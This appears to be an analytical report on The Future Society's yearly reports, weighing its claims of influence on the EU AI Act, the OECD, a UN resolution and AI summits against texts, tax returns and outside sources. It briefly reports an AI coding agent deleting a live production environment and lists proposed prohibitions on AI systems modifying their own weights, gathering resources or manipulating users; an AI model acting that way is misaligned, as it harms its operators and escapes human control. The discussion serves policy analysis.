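# The Future Society's annual reports on its AI governance work

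## The Future Society and its yearly reports

The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit organisation that tries to influence how governments and international bodies regulate artificial intelligence. Its staff write policy reports, answer public consultations, run conferences and advise officials who are drafting AI laws or national strategies. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded TFS in 2014 and, according to his OECD speaker biography, *Nicolas Miailhe*, first incubated it at the Harvard Kennedy School of Government. It later became independent. TFS's *Press Room* describes the organisation as based in the US and Europe, with a mission to "align AI through better governance".

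For tax purposes, TFS is an American charity with an address in Boston. It has been exempt from US income tax since May 2017, according to *The Future Society*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website where the Capital Research Center, a conservative American think tank, catalogues advocacy groups. The exemption, under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, lets donors deduct their gifts and limits how much the charity can lobby legislators.

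Miailhe ran TFS until December 2023. A later biography, *Nicolas Miailhe*, describes him as head of PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that evaluates AI models. TFS announced the change of leadership in March 2024. The new executive director, Nicolas Moës, is an economist who had already worked on drafting the EU's AI law and on the mechanisms for enforcing it, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës*. He also sits on international and European committees that write technical standards for AI.

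### The law, the organisation and the summits

A large part of the work that TFS reports concerns one European law, one international organisation and a series of summits.

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers of these models can comply. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. TFS published its report on 2022 while the text was still being negotiated, and its highlights of 2023 about three weeks after the deal.

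The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. Its members adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. Its staff run an online observatory of national AI policies and convene groups of outside experts, and Miailhe belonged to two of those groups. According to its *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025), the OECD was to launch a framework on 7 February 2025 through which AI developers report how they apply a code of conduct drawn up by the G7 countries.

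The AI summits bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Britain held the first in November 2023, South Korea the next in May 2024, France the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India another in February 2026. They usually end in non-binding declarations, which governments may decline to sign. Before the Paris summit, Kuwait Times' *Paris to host world's largest global summit on AI action* reported that France expected nearly a hundred heads of state and government and a thousand civil society participants. A nonprofit that claims to have shaped such a summit was competing with many others for the organisers' attention.

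"GPAI" means general-purpose AI in Moës's biography, but the Global Partnership on AI in Miailhe's biography and in TFS's older posts. TFS has worked on both. The partnership is an intergovernmental initiative from 2020 that has since merged its work with the OECD's.

### Four documents in two years

Between January 2023 and January 2025, TFS published four documents, each reviewing a year of its work. Their formats differ, which makes them awkward to compare.

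TFS opened 2023 with a newsletter called "New year. New TFS." It went out while Miailhe was chief executive, after TFS changed its strategy in 2022. In TFS's index of its website posts, the newsletter's pictures are labeled for the first quarter of 2023. One of them concerns Tunisia, where TFS had been helping with a national AI strategy.

The 2022 Annual Report followed in spring 2023. It is the only formal annual report of the four, a PDF with its own cover and a web page to announce it. InfluenceWatch cites it for a range of work:

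- TFS's yearly conference, the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law;
- an online course on AI in the courts, made with UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the Open Society Foundations;
- a model protocol for using AI to search documents in lawsuits;
- help for Ghana and Tunisia with their AI policies;
- proposals for strengthening EU rules.

How candid a report like this is depends a good deal on whether it includes accounts and names its funders. InfluenceWatch relies on the annual report seven times for what TFS did, but takes its income and spending figures from tax returns, and its grant information from grant databases and a website that tracks EU lobbying. The profile's writer would probably have used the report's accounts if it had any, but this is weak evidence because such writers often prefer official filings.

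"Our 2023 highlights" is a web post from the very end of December 2023, the month in which Miailhe stepped down. Its only picture is a thank-you image. "Closing 2024, Looking Ahead to 2025" is a director's message from the beginning of January 2025, when Moës was in charge. TFS published it with a group photograph of the team, at a web address that reads "happy new year 2025". Both are seasonal letters to friends and supporters, so they are likely to contain little self-criticism.

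TFS seems to have published no fuller report on 2023 or 2024, and no review of 2025. The index of its posts listed none on 20 August 2026, though it would not include a PDF that TFS put online without a post. The closest thing to a review of 2025 is The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), which covers only the Athens Roundtable, a meeting of 140 people in London on 4 December 2025. For an account of the whole year, readers have to piece together separate posts on drafts of the Code of Practice in the spring, AI red lines (proposed international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses or behaviours of AI) in July and September, whistleblowers in the summer, and the response to AI incidents in November.

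US law does not require a charity to publish a narrative annual report, so TFS can choose the format and leave out missed targets or projects that produced no results. This makes omissions hard to interpret. If a project fills a page of the 2022 report and is missing from a New Year message two years later, TFS may have dropped the project, or the writer may have run out of room.

### Outputs and influence claims

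The yearly reports mix statements about outputs with claims of influence, and the two need very different evidence. Outputs are things TFS itself produced, such as reports, events and consultation responses. Claims of influence are that TFS's work changed what a government or international body decided.

One example of The Future Society's (TFS) output is the 2022 Athens Roundtable, which had over 1,000 participants from 112 countries, according to InfluenceWatch's summary of the annual report. TFS's *Fourth Edition of The Athens Roundtable Program* (2022) lists the event for 1 and 2 December 2022 at the European Parliament in Brussels, with the option of attending online. TFS organised it with the European Law Observatory on New Technologies, and the co-hosts included the Parliament, UNESCO, the OECD and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. With so many outside institutions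 involved, the event almost certainly took place. The attendance figure is less certain, because the programme was written before the conference and can't confirm how many people came. The figure also presumably includes online participants.

Outside confirmation of this sort is fairly easy to find for outputs. *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*, the OECD's review of its own AI work in 2024, credits TFS as the organiser of a later edition of the Roundtable. But an event can take place as described and change nothing. In *Civil society*, an article on the OECD's AI website, the organisers describe the Roundtable's purpose as dialogue and collective action across government, industry, civil society and academia. A headcount is evidence that the dialogue took place, but provides very little evidence of collective action.

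Even outputs can be hard to assign to a year. InfluenceWatch, citing the annual report, dates the launch of the UNESCO course to 2022. TFS's own post on the launch includes screenshots from December 2021, and a separate post marks the end of a pilot phase. Probably the pilot began in one year and the full course in the next, or InfluenceWatch simplified. Either way, the course could accurately have appeared in two yearly reports.

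TFS's work in Ghana is hard to classify as either an output or an influence claim. According to InfluenceWatch's summary, the annual report credits TFS with supporting the governments of Ghana and Tunisia as they developed AI policies, ethical guidelines and plans for carrying them out. Part of this is plainly output. The Future Society's *Cross-Ministerial Consultation Workshop for Ghana's National AI Strategy* describes a third high-level workshop that TFS and its partners held with public officials on 11 August to go through draft recommendations. "Supporting" a government can mean no more than holding such a workshop. It becomes an influence claim if it implies that TFS's involvement changed Ghana's strategy, and testing that would require the drafts from before and after the workshop.

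*International AI Governance*, a page that collects The Future Society's (TFS) work in the field, has a March 2024 headline stating that TFS's feedback was "reflected in" a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The phrase goes too far because it suggests that diplomats took up what TFS had sent them, when a resemblance between the two texts would be enough to make it sound right. Such a resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since dozens of organisations ask for the same things in nearly the same words.

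To support a claim of influence properly, TFS would have to show that it asked for something specific, that it asked before officials settled the text, and that the officials would probably not have written the same thing anyway. Outsiders can sometimes check the first two conditions from public documents. The third is harder to establish because usually only the officials know what they would have written, and they rarely discuss it.

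The two directors' biographies differ in how much influence they claim. Moës's describes him as "active on" the drafting of the EU AI Act, which means only that he did some work on it. Miailhe's claims far more, calling his contributions "instrumental in establishing foundational governance frameworks" for AI in the European Union, the United States and the world at large.

### What a tax return adds

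Form 990, the yearly return that US nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service, is the main document about TFS whose format TFS doesn't choose. The form is the same for every organisation that files it, the public has a right to see it, and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. InfluenceWatch lists TFS's returns from 2016 onward. TFS filed a shorter version for small organisations up to 2018 and the full form from 2019.

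The full form separates gifts and grants from fees the organisation earned for its services. It also gives total spending, assets, debts and the pay of directors and senior officers. TFS's accounting year ends in December, so each return covers the same twelve months as a yearly report and can be compared with it. It's best to use the returns themselves, because InfluenceWatch gives one total for TFS's 2020 income in its text and a different one in its table.

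Form 990 is much less useful for checking claims of influence. TFS uses it to describe what its largest programmes achieved and to report how much it spent on each. The spending figures are useful because they show where the money went, which may differ from what the yearly report emphasises. But TFS writes the descriptions itself, and the tax authority does not check whether a foreign parliament changed a clause on TFS's advice. An influence claim that appears in both a yearly report and a Form 990 therefore still comes from only one source.

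The returns also give incomplete information about funders, since a charity of TFS's type may withhold donors' names from the public copy. Some of the missing information is available elsewhere, because some foundations publish their grants and organisations that lobby EU institutions declare funding in a public register. InfluenceWatch found the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2022 grant to TFS in the foundation's database, and the programme of that year's Athens Roundtable lists the foundation as a partner.

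## What the reports claim about the EU AI Act

TFS makes its plainest claim to have changed a law in the title of a 2023 web page, "Policy achievements in the EU AI Act". TFS had no vote on the Act, so the claim must mean that the people who wrote the text took TFS's advice. Part of the work behind the claim concerned regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision before release. TFS also wrote about rules for general-purpose models, the design of a European AI Office, and enforcement, which it covered in the paper "Giving Agency to the AI Act".

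### From proposals to achievements

According to InfluenceWatch, TFS began working with EU policymakers in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the Act. InfluenceWatch lists safety, risk management and fundamental rights among the subjects of that work. The 2022 annual report's claim that TFS proposed stronger EU rules is modest, since anyone can make a proposal.

The language grew bolder in 2023, when TFS published a detailed scheme for general-purpose models in September and negotiators reached their deal in December.

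The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) appeared in January 2024, three days before the member states' ambassadors voted on the text. It praises the transparency duties for all general-purpose models, the testing and cybersecurity duties for the riskiest ones, the new AI Office, and the panel of independent experts that advises the office. As expected in a letter written to win a vote, it acknowledges no weaknesses in the law. It also doesn't claim credit for any of the provisions it praises.

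From late 2024, TFS worked mainly on how the Act would operate. It focused first on the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, then on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision.

### The texts before and after

Negotiators built the Act from three texts: the Commission's proposal, the position national governments agreed on in the Council in December 2022, and the position Parliament adopted in June 2023. Comparing the versions shows when the main changes appeared in the areas where TFS was active.

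| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Optional for member states | Optional | At least one in each member state | At least one in each member state, alone or shared (Article 57) |
| General-purpose AI | No separate rules | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow | Duties for all "foundation models", with extra ones for generative AI | Duties for all models (Article 53), with extra ones for models with "systemic risk" (Articles 51 and 55) |
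| EU-level body | A board of national authorities | A stronger board | An independent AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission (Article 64), plus a board |

### Tiers for general-purpose models

TFS has its best case here, because it asked for something specific at the right time. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) came out on 27 September, after Parliament had fixed its position and about ten weeks before the deal. TFS proposed three tiers, with more duties at each step up:

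- generative AI systems, meaning products built on top of a model, from more than 400 providers;
- "Type-I" general-purpose models, from about 14 providers;
- "Type-II" models, the cutting edge, from about 10 providers, six of which also made Type-I models.

A model's tier would depend on the generality of its capabilities, which TFS thought predicted risk quite well. Generality is hard to measure, so TFS suggested using the amount of training computation as a stand-in. A company knows this figure and can predict it before training, because computing is one of its largest costs. Regulators would update the measure until a better one came along.

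The final law largely resembles TFS's proposal. Article 53 sets duties for nearly all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can change this threshold as technology develops. Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial. Neither the Council's text nor Parliament's had split models by training compute, so this part of the law changed after TFS made its proposal.

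But TFS was only one of several possible sources. In a lobbying paper from October, Google (2023) describes tiers as an idea for bringing the Council and Parliament together. Google was responding to a discussion already under way, and its objections to using compute, user numbers or training data suggest that several criteria were being considered. It wanted regulators to judge models by their performance in evaluations instead. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and required the Commerce Department to keep it up to date. European negotiators therefore had a government precedent for a compute threshold nearly six weeks before their own deal, which set a threshold ten times lower.

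Google's paper also shows how this sort of comparison can give organizations credit too easily. The final law went against Google on compute, but Google also asked for voluntary codes to settle how companies should assess and reduce risks, and Article 56 provides for a code of practice. A standard that credits TFS with the compute threshold would also let Google claim the code of practice as a policy achievement.

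The details of the threshold count somewhat against TFS. When negotiators struck the deal, only GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was thought to exceed the threshold, according to *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, the European AI & Society Fund's collection of reactions from nonprofits. TFS had wanted about ten providers in the top tier. If the negotiators were working from its blueprint, they adopted the method but set the threshold much higher. Training runs have since grown, so the same threshold now covers many more models.

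TFS's description of the result as "risk-based" is also open to dispute. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, treats the general-purpose category as inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. Most of the Act sorts AI by use, so the same software can be high-risk in a hospital and unregulated in a video game, but the tiers for general-purpose models sort them by what they can do, before anyone has chosen a use. TFS would presumably reply that a very capable model has too many uses to check one at a time. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, calls the threshold possibly imperfect but the best mechanism available.

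It is plausible that TFS helped make a compute threshold credible to EU policymakers, but much less likely that the Act has one only because of TFS.

### Sandboxes

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the concept to British financial regulation in 2016. EU governments adopted conclusions on sandboxes in 2020, as ForHumanity's *Europe’s AI Sandboxes* (2023) recounts, and the Commission included them in its proposal for the Act in 2021. A claim to have put sandboxes into the Act would therefore be wrong. Santos et al. (2023) describe the sandboxes' purpose in the proposal as helping AI systems move from development to the market.

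The Commission and the Council left each country free to decide whether to have a sandbox, but Parliament's text of June 2023 required at least one, and the final law kept that requirement. TFS could reasonably claim to have contributed to this change if it had asked for a compulsory sandbox before Parliament settled its text. It could also claim influence on a narrower point, such as which companies get priority or what legal protection they have during a test.

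Others also had reasons to want the sandboxes. In its January 2024 statement, TFS cites the European Digital SME Alliance, a lobby for small technology companies, as welcoming them. Small companies stand to gain from free advice on a complicated law, and politicians of most parties want to be seen helping such companies.

### The AI Office

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left enforcement to national authorities, coordinated by a board. This was weak for general-purpose models because each of the 27 authorities would have needed staff who could examine the same few systems. Parliament proposed an independent AI Office in June 2023. A month later the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published recommendations for the final negotiations, including one section on the AI Office and several on general-purpose AI. TFS's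 papers on enforcement and on the Office are part of this debate.

The final law keeps Parliament's name for the Office but places it inside the Commission instead of making it independent. The Office also gained powers that Parliament had not planned to give a separate body. According to the European Commission, the Office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions. The Commission had strong reasons to prefer this design. It had created the Office in January 2024, before the Act passed, through its *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office*, which gives the Office a key role in investigations, testing and enforcement.

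The EU AI Office needs enough staff to use its broad powers. The Commission says the Office has more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and administrative assistants. In *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute describes candidates taking other jobs during an application process that lasts months. The Office can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities. The Centre for Future Generations warns that weak enforcement capacity could make the Act a "paper tiger". If TFS counts the Office as an achievement, it should also discuss the Office's staffing.

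### Why the texts cannot settle the cause

Comparing texts shows that TFS did not introduce sandboxes, and that the compute threshold was added late enough for TFS to have affected it. It cannot show why a negotiator accepted a clause, because the decisive bargaining took place in private. In a set of slides, Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the Act, calls the Council the "black box" of EU policymaking. He also describes fierce lobbying by organisations with very large budgets. TFS reported total spending of $725,188 in 2021, for all its work worldwide, which made it a small organisation among the many trying to influence the Act. It could still have had influence, because a good technical paper can matter more than a large budget when officials lack expertise.

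Better evidence would be an email in which an official asks TFS for wording, a draft that copies an unusual phrase from a TFS paper, or a negotiator's account of where a clause came from. That account would be weaker evidence if the negotiator had since taken a job or an advisory role at TFS, because they would then share TFS's interest in getting credit for the clause.

### The Code of Practice

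The EU AI Office published the first draft of the Code of Practice on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Future Society's newsletter that month included an opinion article on the Code.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025. The European Commission announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that this draft opened the last round of drafting, after which the drafters would use comments on it to finish the Code. TFS responded with "Closing the Gap", a preliminary analysis that made five recommendations, one for each area where it thought the draft fell short.

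Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, like TFS, wanted changes. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that they wrote to the Commission to object that assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The final Code partly met their objection. Companies that sign it have to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they decide which systemic risks their models pose. They must also assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Any nonprofit that had asked for attention to fundamental rights could present the change as a success, but the seven legislators deserve more of the credit.

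The number of contributors makes credit even harder to assign. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an article on a legal blog, gives the figure as more than 1,400. Finding one of TFS's five recommendations in the final Code would be weak evidence of TFS's influence unless few other contributors had recommended the same thing.

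Success with the Code also matters less than success with the Act, because signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

### The provisions in late 2026

Some parts of the Act that TFS worked on have fared better than others. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the law and give companies more time. Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council still had to adopt it formally, according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*.

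The deadline for each country to have an AI regulatory sandbox was postponed by a year. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. *Sweet and sour changes to the EU AI Act almost finalized*, a summary of the amendments by the law firm Reed Smith, gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027. Two months before Parliament's vote, Marcelin had reported that researchers saw problems with the sandboxes' timing, their design and the differences between countries.

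The high-risk rules, which TFS had praised in January 2024 as direct protection for citizens, were pushed back further. According to Reed Smith, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, a year late. TFS had argued for approving the Act quickly because a replacement would take at least two more years. Under the amendments, the first of these protections will take effect almost four years after that statement.

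The rules for general-purpose models held up better. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026. The amendments clarify the Office's supervision of some systems built on general-purpose models, while leaving areas such as policing, border control and the courts to national authorities. These rules are probably the most encouraging part of the record for TFS, though the Office has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

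AI agents are the largest gap that people in TFS's own circle have pointed out. In an April 2025 talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a TFS researcher presented a report that treats an agent as a general-purpose model with extra software that lets it act in the world. On this view, both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models can apply, depending on how the agent is classified. TFS matched possible safeguards to articles of the Act and put particular responsibility on model providers because they have the most expertise and money.

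A year later, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), an article that TFS lists in its press room, was less hopeful. Gardhouse and Oueslati find critical gaps in how the law handles agents' performance, misuse, privacy, equity and human oversight. One of their examples is from December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment. They point out that legislators did not have agents in mind when they wrote the Act. TFS's September 2023 blueprint was not written with agents in mind either, at least in its main scheme, which sorted models by their general capabilities and had no separate tier for systems that act on their own.

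## What the reports claim about the OECD, the UN and AI summits

Outside the EU, TFS has mostly worked on non-binding texts: the OECD's AI principles, the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI and the closing declarations of AI summits. No court will enforce these texts, so diplomats have less reason to fight over the wording. That probably makes influence easier to get than in Brussels, but it also makes each success worth less.

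### The OECD

TFS's link to the OECD's AI principles is through AIGO, a group of more than 50 specialists that the OECD set up in 2018 to advise on what the principles should contain. Member governments then negotiated the final text. TFS's list of international work has an entry under the group's name, but the summary beneath it describes a conference with more than 300 participants and 50 speakers. If TFS's contribution was Miailhe's seat in the group, he was one of more than 50 members, and the entry mentions no principle or phrase that came from him.

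There is even less evidence for the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. The 2022 framework sorts systems by the people they affect, their economic setting, their data, the model and the task. TFS's list has no entry for it. The closest entry is an invitation to developers of AI systems used against COVID-19 to supply information about them, under a headline about classifying such systems. That may have been a useful exercise in classification, but it is not evidence that TFS helped design the OECD's framework. Another entry covers a report that TFS wrote for the OECD's online observatory, mapping opportunities and risks along the AI value chain, which is plainly an output.

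The OECD's own publications confirm that it works with The Future Society (TFS), which is much weaker evidence than proof of influence would be. The OECD co-hosted the Athens Roundtable in 2024, and *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance* (Iliadis, 2024) announced that edition on the OECD's AI website. Niki Iliadis directs TFS's work on global AI governance, so TFS was writing about itself. A later TFS post there carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the OECD's.

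TFS makes a broader claim in its Form 990 for 2024, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces in *The Future Society Inc*. TFS describes itself there as "shaping UN and OECD consultations" through two publications on international coordination. It also says it contributed to the OECD-IEEE Global Trust Challenge and supported the UN technology envoy's work on spotting future developments. A consultation comes before a decision, so TFS could have shaped the questions or supplied half the answers without changing the decision.

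### The UN resolution of March 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, according to Sullivan (2024), *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. TFS had commented on a draft earlier in the year. The week after the vote, TFS stated in the headline of a post that its feedback was "reflected in" the resolution.

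The timing is plausible. The trade news site SVConline reports three months of negotiations, so comments sent in January or February could have reached the drafters before the text was final. But neither the headline nor the summary under it specifies which of the resolution's many provisions TFS had in mind, and most of the provisions it could mean have an obvious source elsewhere.

The draft resolution's main themes can be ruled out as The Future Society's contribution. *US spearheads first UN resolution on artificial intelligence*, Lederer's Associated Press story from before the vote, describes a text meant to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and to give developing countries equal access to it. Both themes stayed in the final version, but the three adjectives were already in the title of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and equal access was the stated purpose of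 the American proposal.

The passages on human rights are no more promising. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* quotes a call on states to "refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It also quotes the principle that people have the same rights online as offline, which UN bodies have repeated since 2012.

Any match between TFS's comments and the adopted text is most likely to be in the practical measures. *UN*, by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, describes measures that range from assessing risks at the design stage to collecting feedback after release. TFS asks for this sort of thing, but so had the G7 countries, including the United States, in their Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers five months earlier. TFS had commented on that code too, through American and European consultations.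 The simplest explanation for any resemblance is that American diplomats reused commitments their government had just made. TFS could refute this explanation by pointing to a phrase that appears in its comments and in the adopted text, but not in the draft or the Hiroshima code.

ARTICLE 19 also complains that the resolution did not go through the Assembly's usual committee process. This could weaken TFS's case, because outsiders had fewer formal ways to influence the draft. It could also strengthen the case, because if a small group of American officials controlled the draft, one well-timed email to the right person might have had a large effect.

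TFS's other UN work is even harder to credit to TFS alone. TFS was one of 25 contributors to a joint submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy from September 2024. The Future of Life Institute designed and coordinated the exercise and let participants give feedback anonymously in every round. This was a sensible way to get frank answers, but it means nobody can trace a recommendation back to TFS.

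### The Athens Roundtable

The Roundtable's published attendance was over 1,000 in 2022 and 140 in 2025, but the two figures appear to cover different groups of people, so the event may not have shrunk.

| Edition | Place | Attendance | Online access | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 1–2 December 2022 | European Parliament, Brussels | Over 1,000 from 112 countries, probably including online participants | Yes | Carrying out and enforcing AI rules |
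| Fifth, 30 November–1 December 2023 | George Washington University, Washington | Unclear | Yes, by Zoom | Foundation models and generative AI |
| Sixth, late 2024 | OECD, Paris | Over 130, apparently in person | Livestream | Accountability in AI governance |
| Seventh, 4 December 2025 | Royal United Services Institute, London | 140, apparently in person | Livestream | Red lines and AI incidents |

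The Future Society's programme for Brussels listed the Thursday session's times for Brussels, the American east coast and the Pacific coast, where it started at seven in the morning. The organisers evidently expected a good part of the audience to be online. The totals for Paris and London fit a one-day meeting in a single building and seem to exclude the livestream audience.

The Washington edition shows that the event gives TFS access to senior policymakers. GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023) reports that several members of Congress took part and lists more than a dozen co-sponsors, including the OECD, UNESCO and the World Bank. Registration was free, according to the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2023). The speakers announced in Newswire's *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington*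 (2023) included Senator Richard Blumenthal, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal on the Act a week later. Few nonprofits of TFS's size can attract a lead negotiator so close to a deal, though nothing suggests that a conversation in Washington changed it.

The stated results of the first three of these editions are modest. TFS describes the Brussels edition as a dialogue about enforcement, and in its tax return it describes the Paris one as "facilitating a day-long dialogue" on the challenges of governing AI. The London edition was more ambitious. It began with a reception at the House of Lords, which the Cooperative AI Foundation hosted for the speakers, according to its *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025). The morning panels were public. In the afternoon,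 participants split into two closed sessions, one on red lines and the other on serious AI incidents.

In its account of the day, The Future Society says governments can use incidents as a warning that an AI system is close to crossing a red line and as evidence for drawing new ones. Participants wanted common reporting formats, secure ways to share information and early warning systems. They also preferred strengthening existing international forums over creating new institutions. No government committed to carrying out these recommendations.

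### The Paris consultation

France gave TFS a more official role before the AI Action Summit of February 2025. TFS ran the summit's consultation with four partners: the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, a technology policy centre at Sciences Po, the French Digital Council, and Make.org, which runs online consultations where people propose and vote on ideas. More than 10,000 citizens joined the public part, according to TFS's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. TFS led the expert part, which involved over 200 people from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. TFS asked them what the summit should aim for and how to put proposals into practice. An interim report covered the first 84 experts, and the final report followed before the summit.

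Neither group was a random sample. People who volunteer for a consultation on AI presumably care about it more than most, so the results are better evidence of what engaged people want than of public opinion.

The Form 990 gives the number of citizens as "11,000+", while TFS's site says "more than 10,000". Both can be true. The site probably rounded down, while the return, which Moës signed in August 2025, used a later or more exact total. The difference in the expert numbers is more awkward, because the site counts 200 experts and the return counts 200 expert groups. Many experts may have answered for their organisations, but counting groups makes the consultation sound considerably larger.

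After the summit, TFS, which had helped prepare it, published a post titled "Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?" This question is easier to answer than most questions about influence because the consultation had produced specific requests, some of which had names. The table compares these requests with the outcomes in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British technology trade association techUK.

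| Priority | What the consultation asked for | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | Scientific cooperation on AI risks; a real role for civil society and poorer countries | The International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts |
| Shared safety standards | A report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight | None |
| Education and work | A global programme of AI education; a task force on disruption to jobs | None |
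| Environment | A "GreenAI Leaderboard"; mandatory efficiency standards | A coalition of 91 partners |
| Public interest | AI for healthcare, climate action and combating disinformation | Current AI, with $400 million |

Public-interest AI had the strongest result, with Current AI providing a substantial $400 million fund for this kind of project. The environmental result is weaker than the table suggests, because a voluntary coalition is far from a mandatory standard. The safety report should hardly count. Its interim version came out in May 2024, so the work was well under way before the consultation. On jobs, governments supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, which falls short of a task force.

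The summit's clear failure was on safety standards. Its final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) presents its aims as serving the public interest and narrowing digital divides. The United States and Britain declined to sign even this statement. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025), published by Euronews, collects reactions from experts at the summit, some of whom called it a missed opportunity.

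The summit also fell short on participation, which the consultation had identified as a priority in its own right. TFS called the consultation a new standard for inclusive policymaking. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), an analysis by the Atlantic Council's digital research unit, found limited opportunities for stakeholders at the summit and argued that engaging them directly would have been more constructive. These views are compatible, since France could consult thousands of people beforehand and still leave them little to do in Paris.

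In the Form 990, TFS says the consultation report "advocated for the inclusion of" concerns about safety and security, global governance, public-interest AI, the future of work, and culture and innovation. This list closely matches the summit's five themes, which Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* sets out, rather than the consultation's five priorities. It drops the environment and education, and the rest is largely an agenda that France had already chosen. A reader who had only the tax return could easily conclude that TFS had persuaded the French government to include these topics.

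### Red lines after Paris

TFS, the French Center for AI Safety and a research centre at Berkeley organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly's annual high-level meetings. The Call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines and ways to enforce them. More than 70 organisations and over 200 prominent individuals signed it, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The signatures show that many well-known people support the idea of red lines, but agreeing on where to draw them is much harder.

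The closed session in London three months later was an attempt at the harder task. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of AI companies and of national AI safety institutes. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), they identified seven areas of unacceptable risk:

- manipulation on a large scale, including harm to children;
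- loss of human control over AI;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- cyberattacks;
- AI running critical infrastructure on its own;
- autonomous weapons and military escalation;
- violations of human rights and justice.

One of the proposed prohibitions would stop AI systems from updating their own weights (the numbers set during training) while in use. Another would deny advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud services, to keep them from gathering resources for themselves. A third would keep a system off the market if it could shift people's beliefs, or create romantic attachments, on a scale that threatened users' autonomy.

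TFS acknowledges that the participants did not fully agree on any of the proposals. It describes them as ideas that "gathered notable support", but gives no vote counts. Participants met under a rule against attributing remarks, and TFS staff used a software platform to help anonymise and analyse the transcripts. This confidentiality was reasonable, since officials and company staff speak more freely in private, but outsiders can't tell whether a proposal had sixty supporters or ten.

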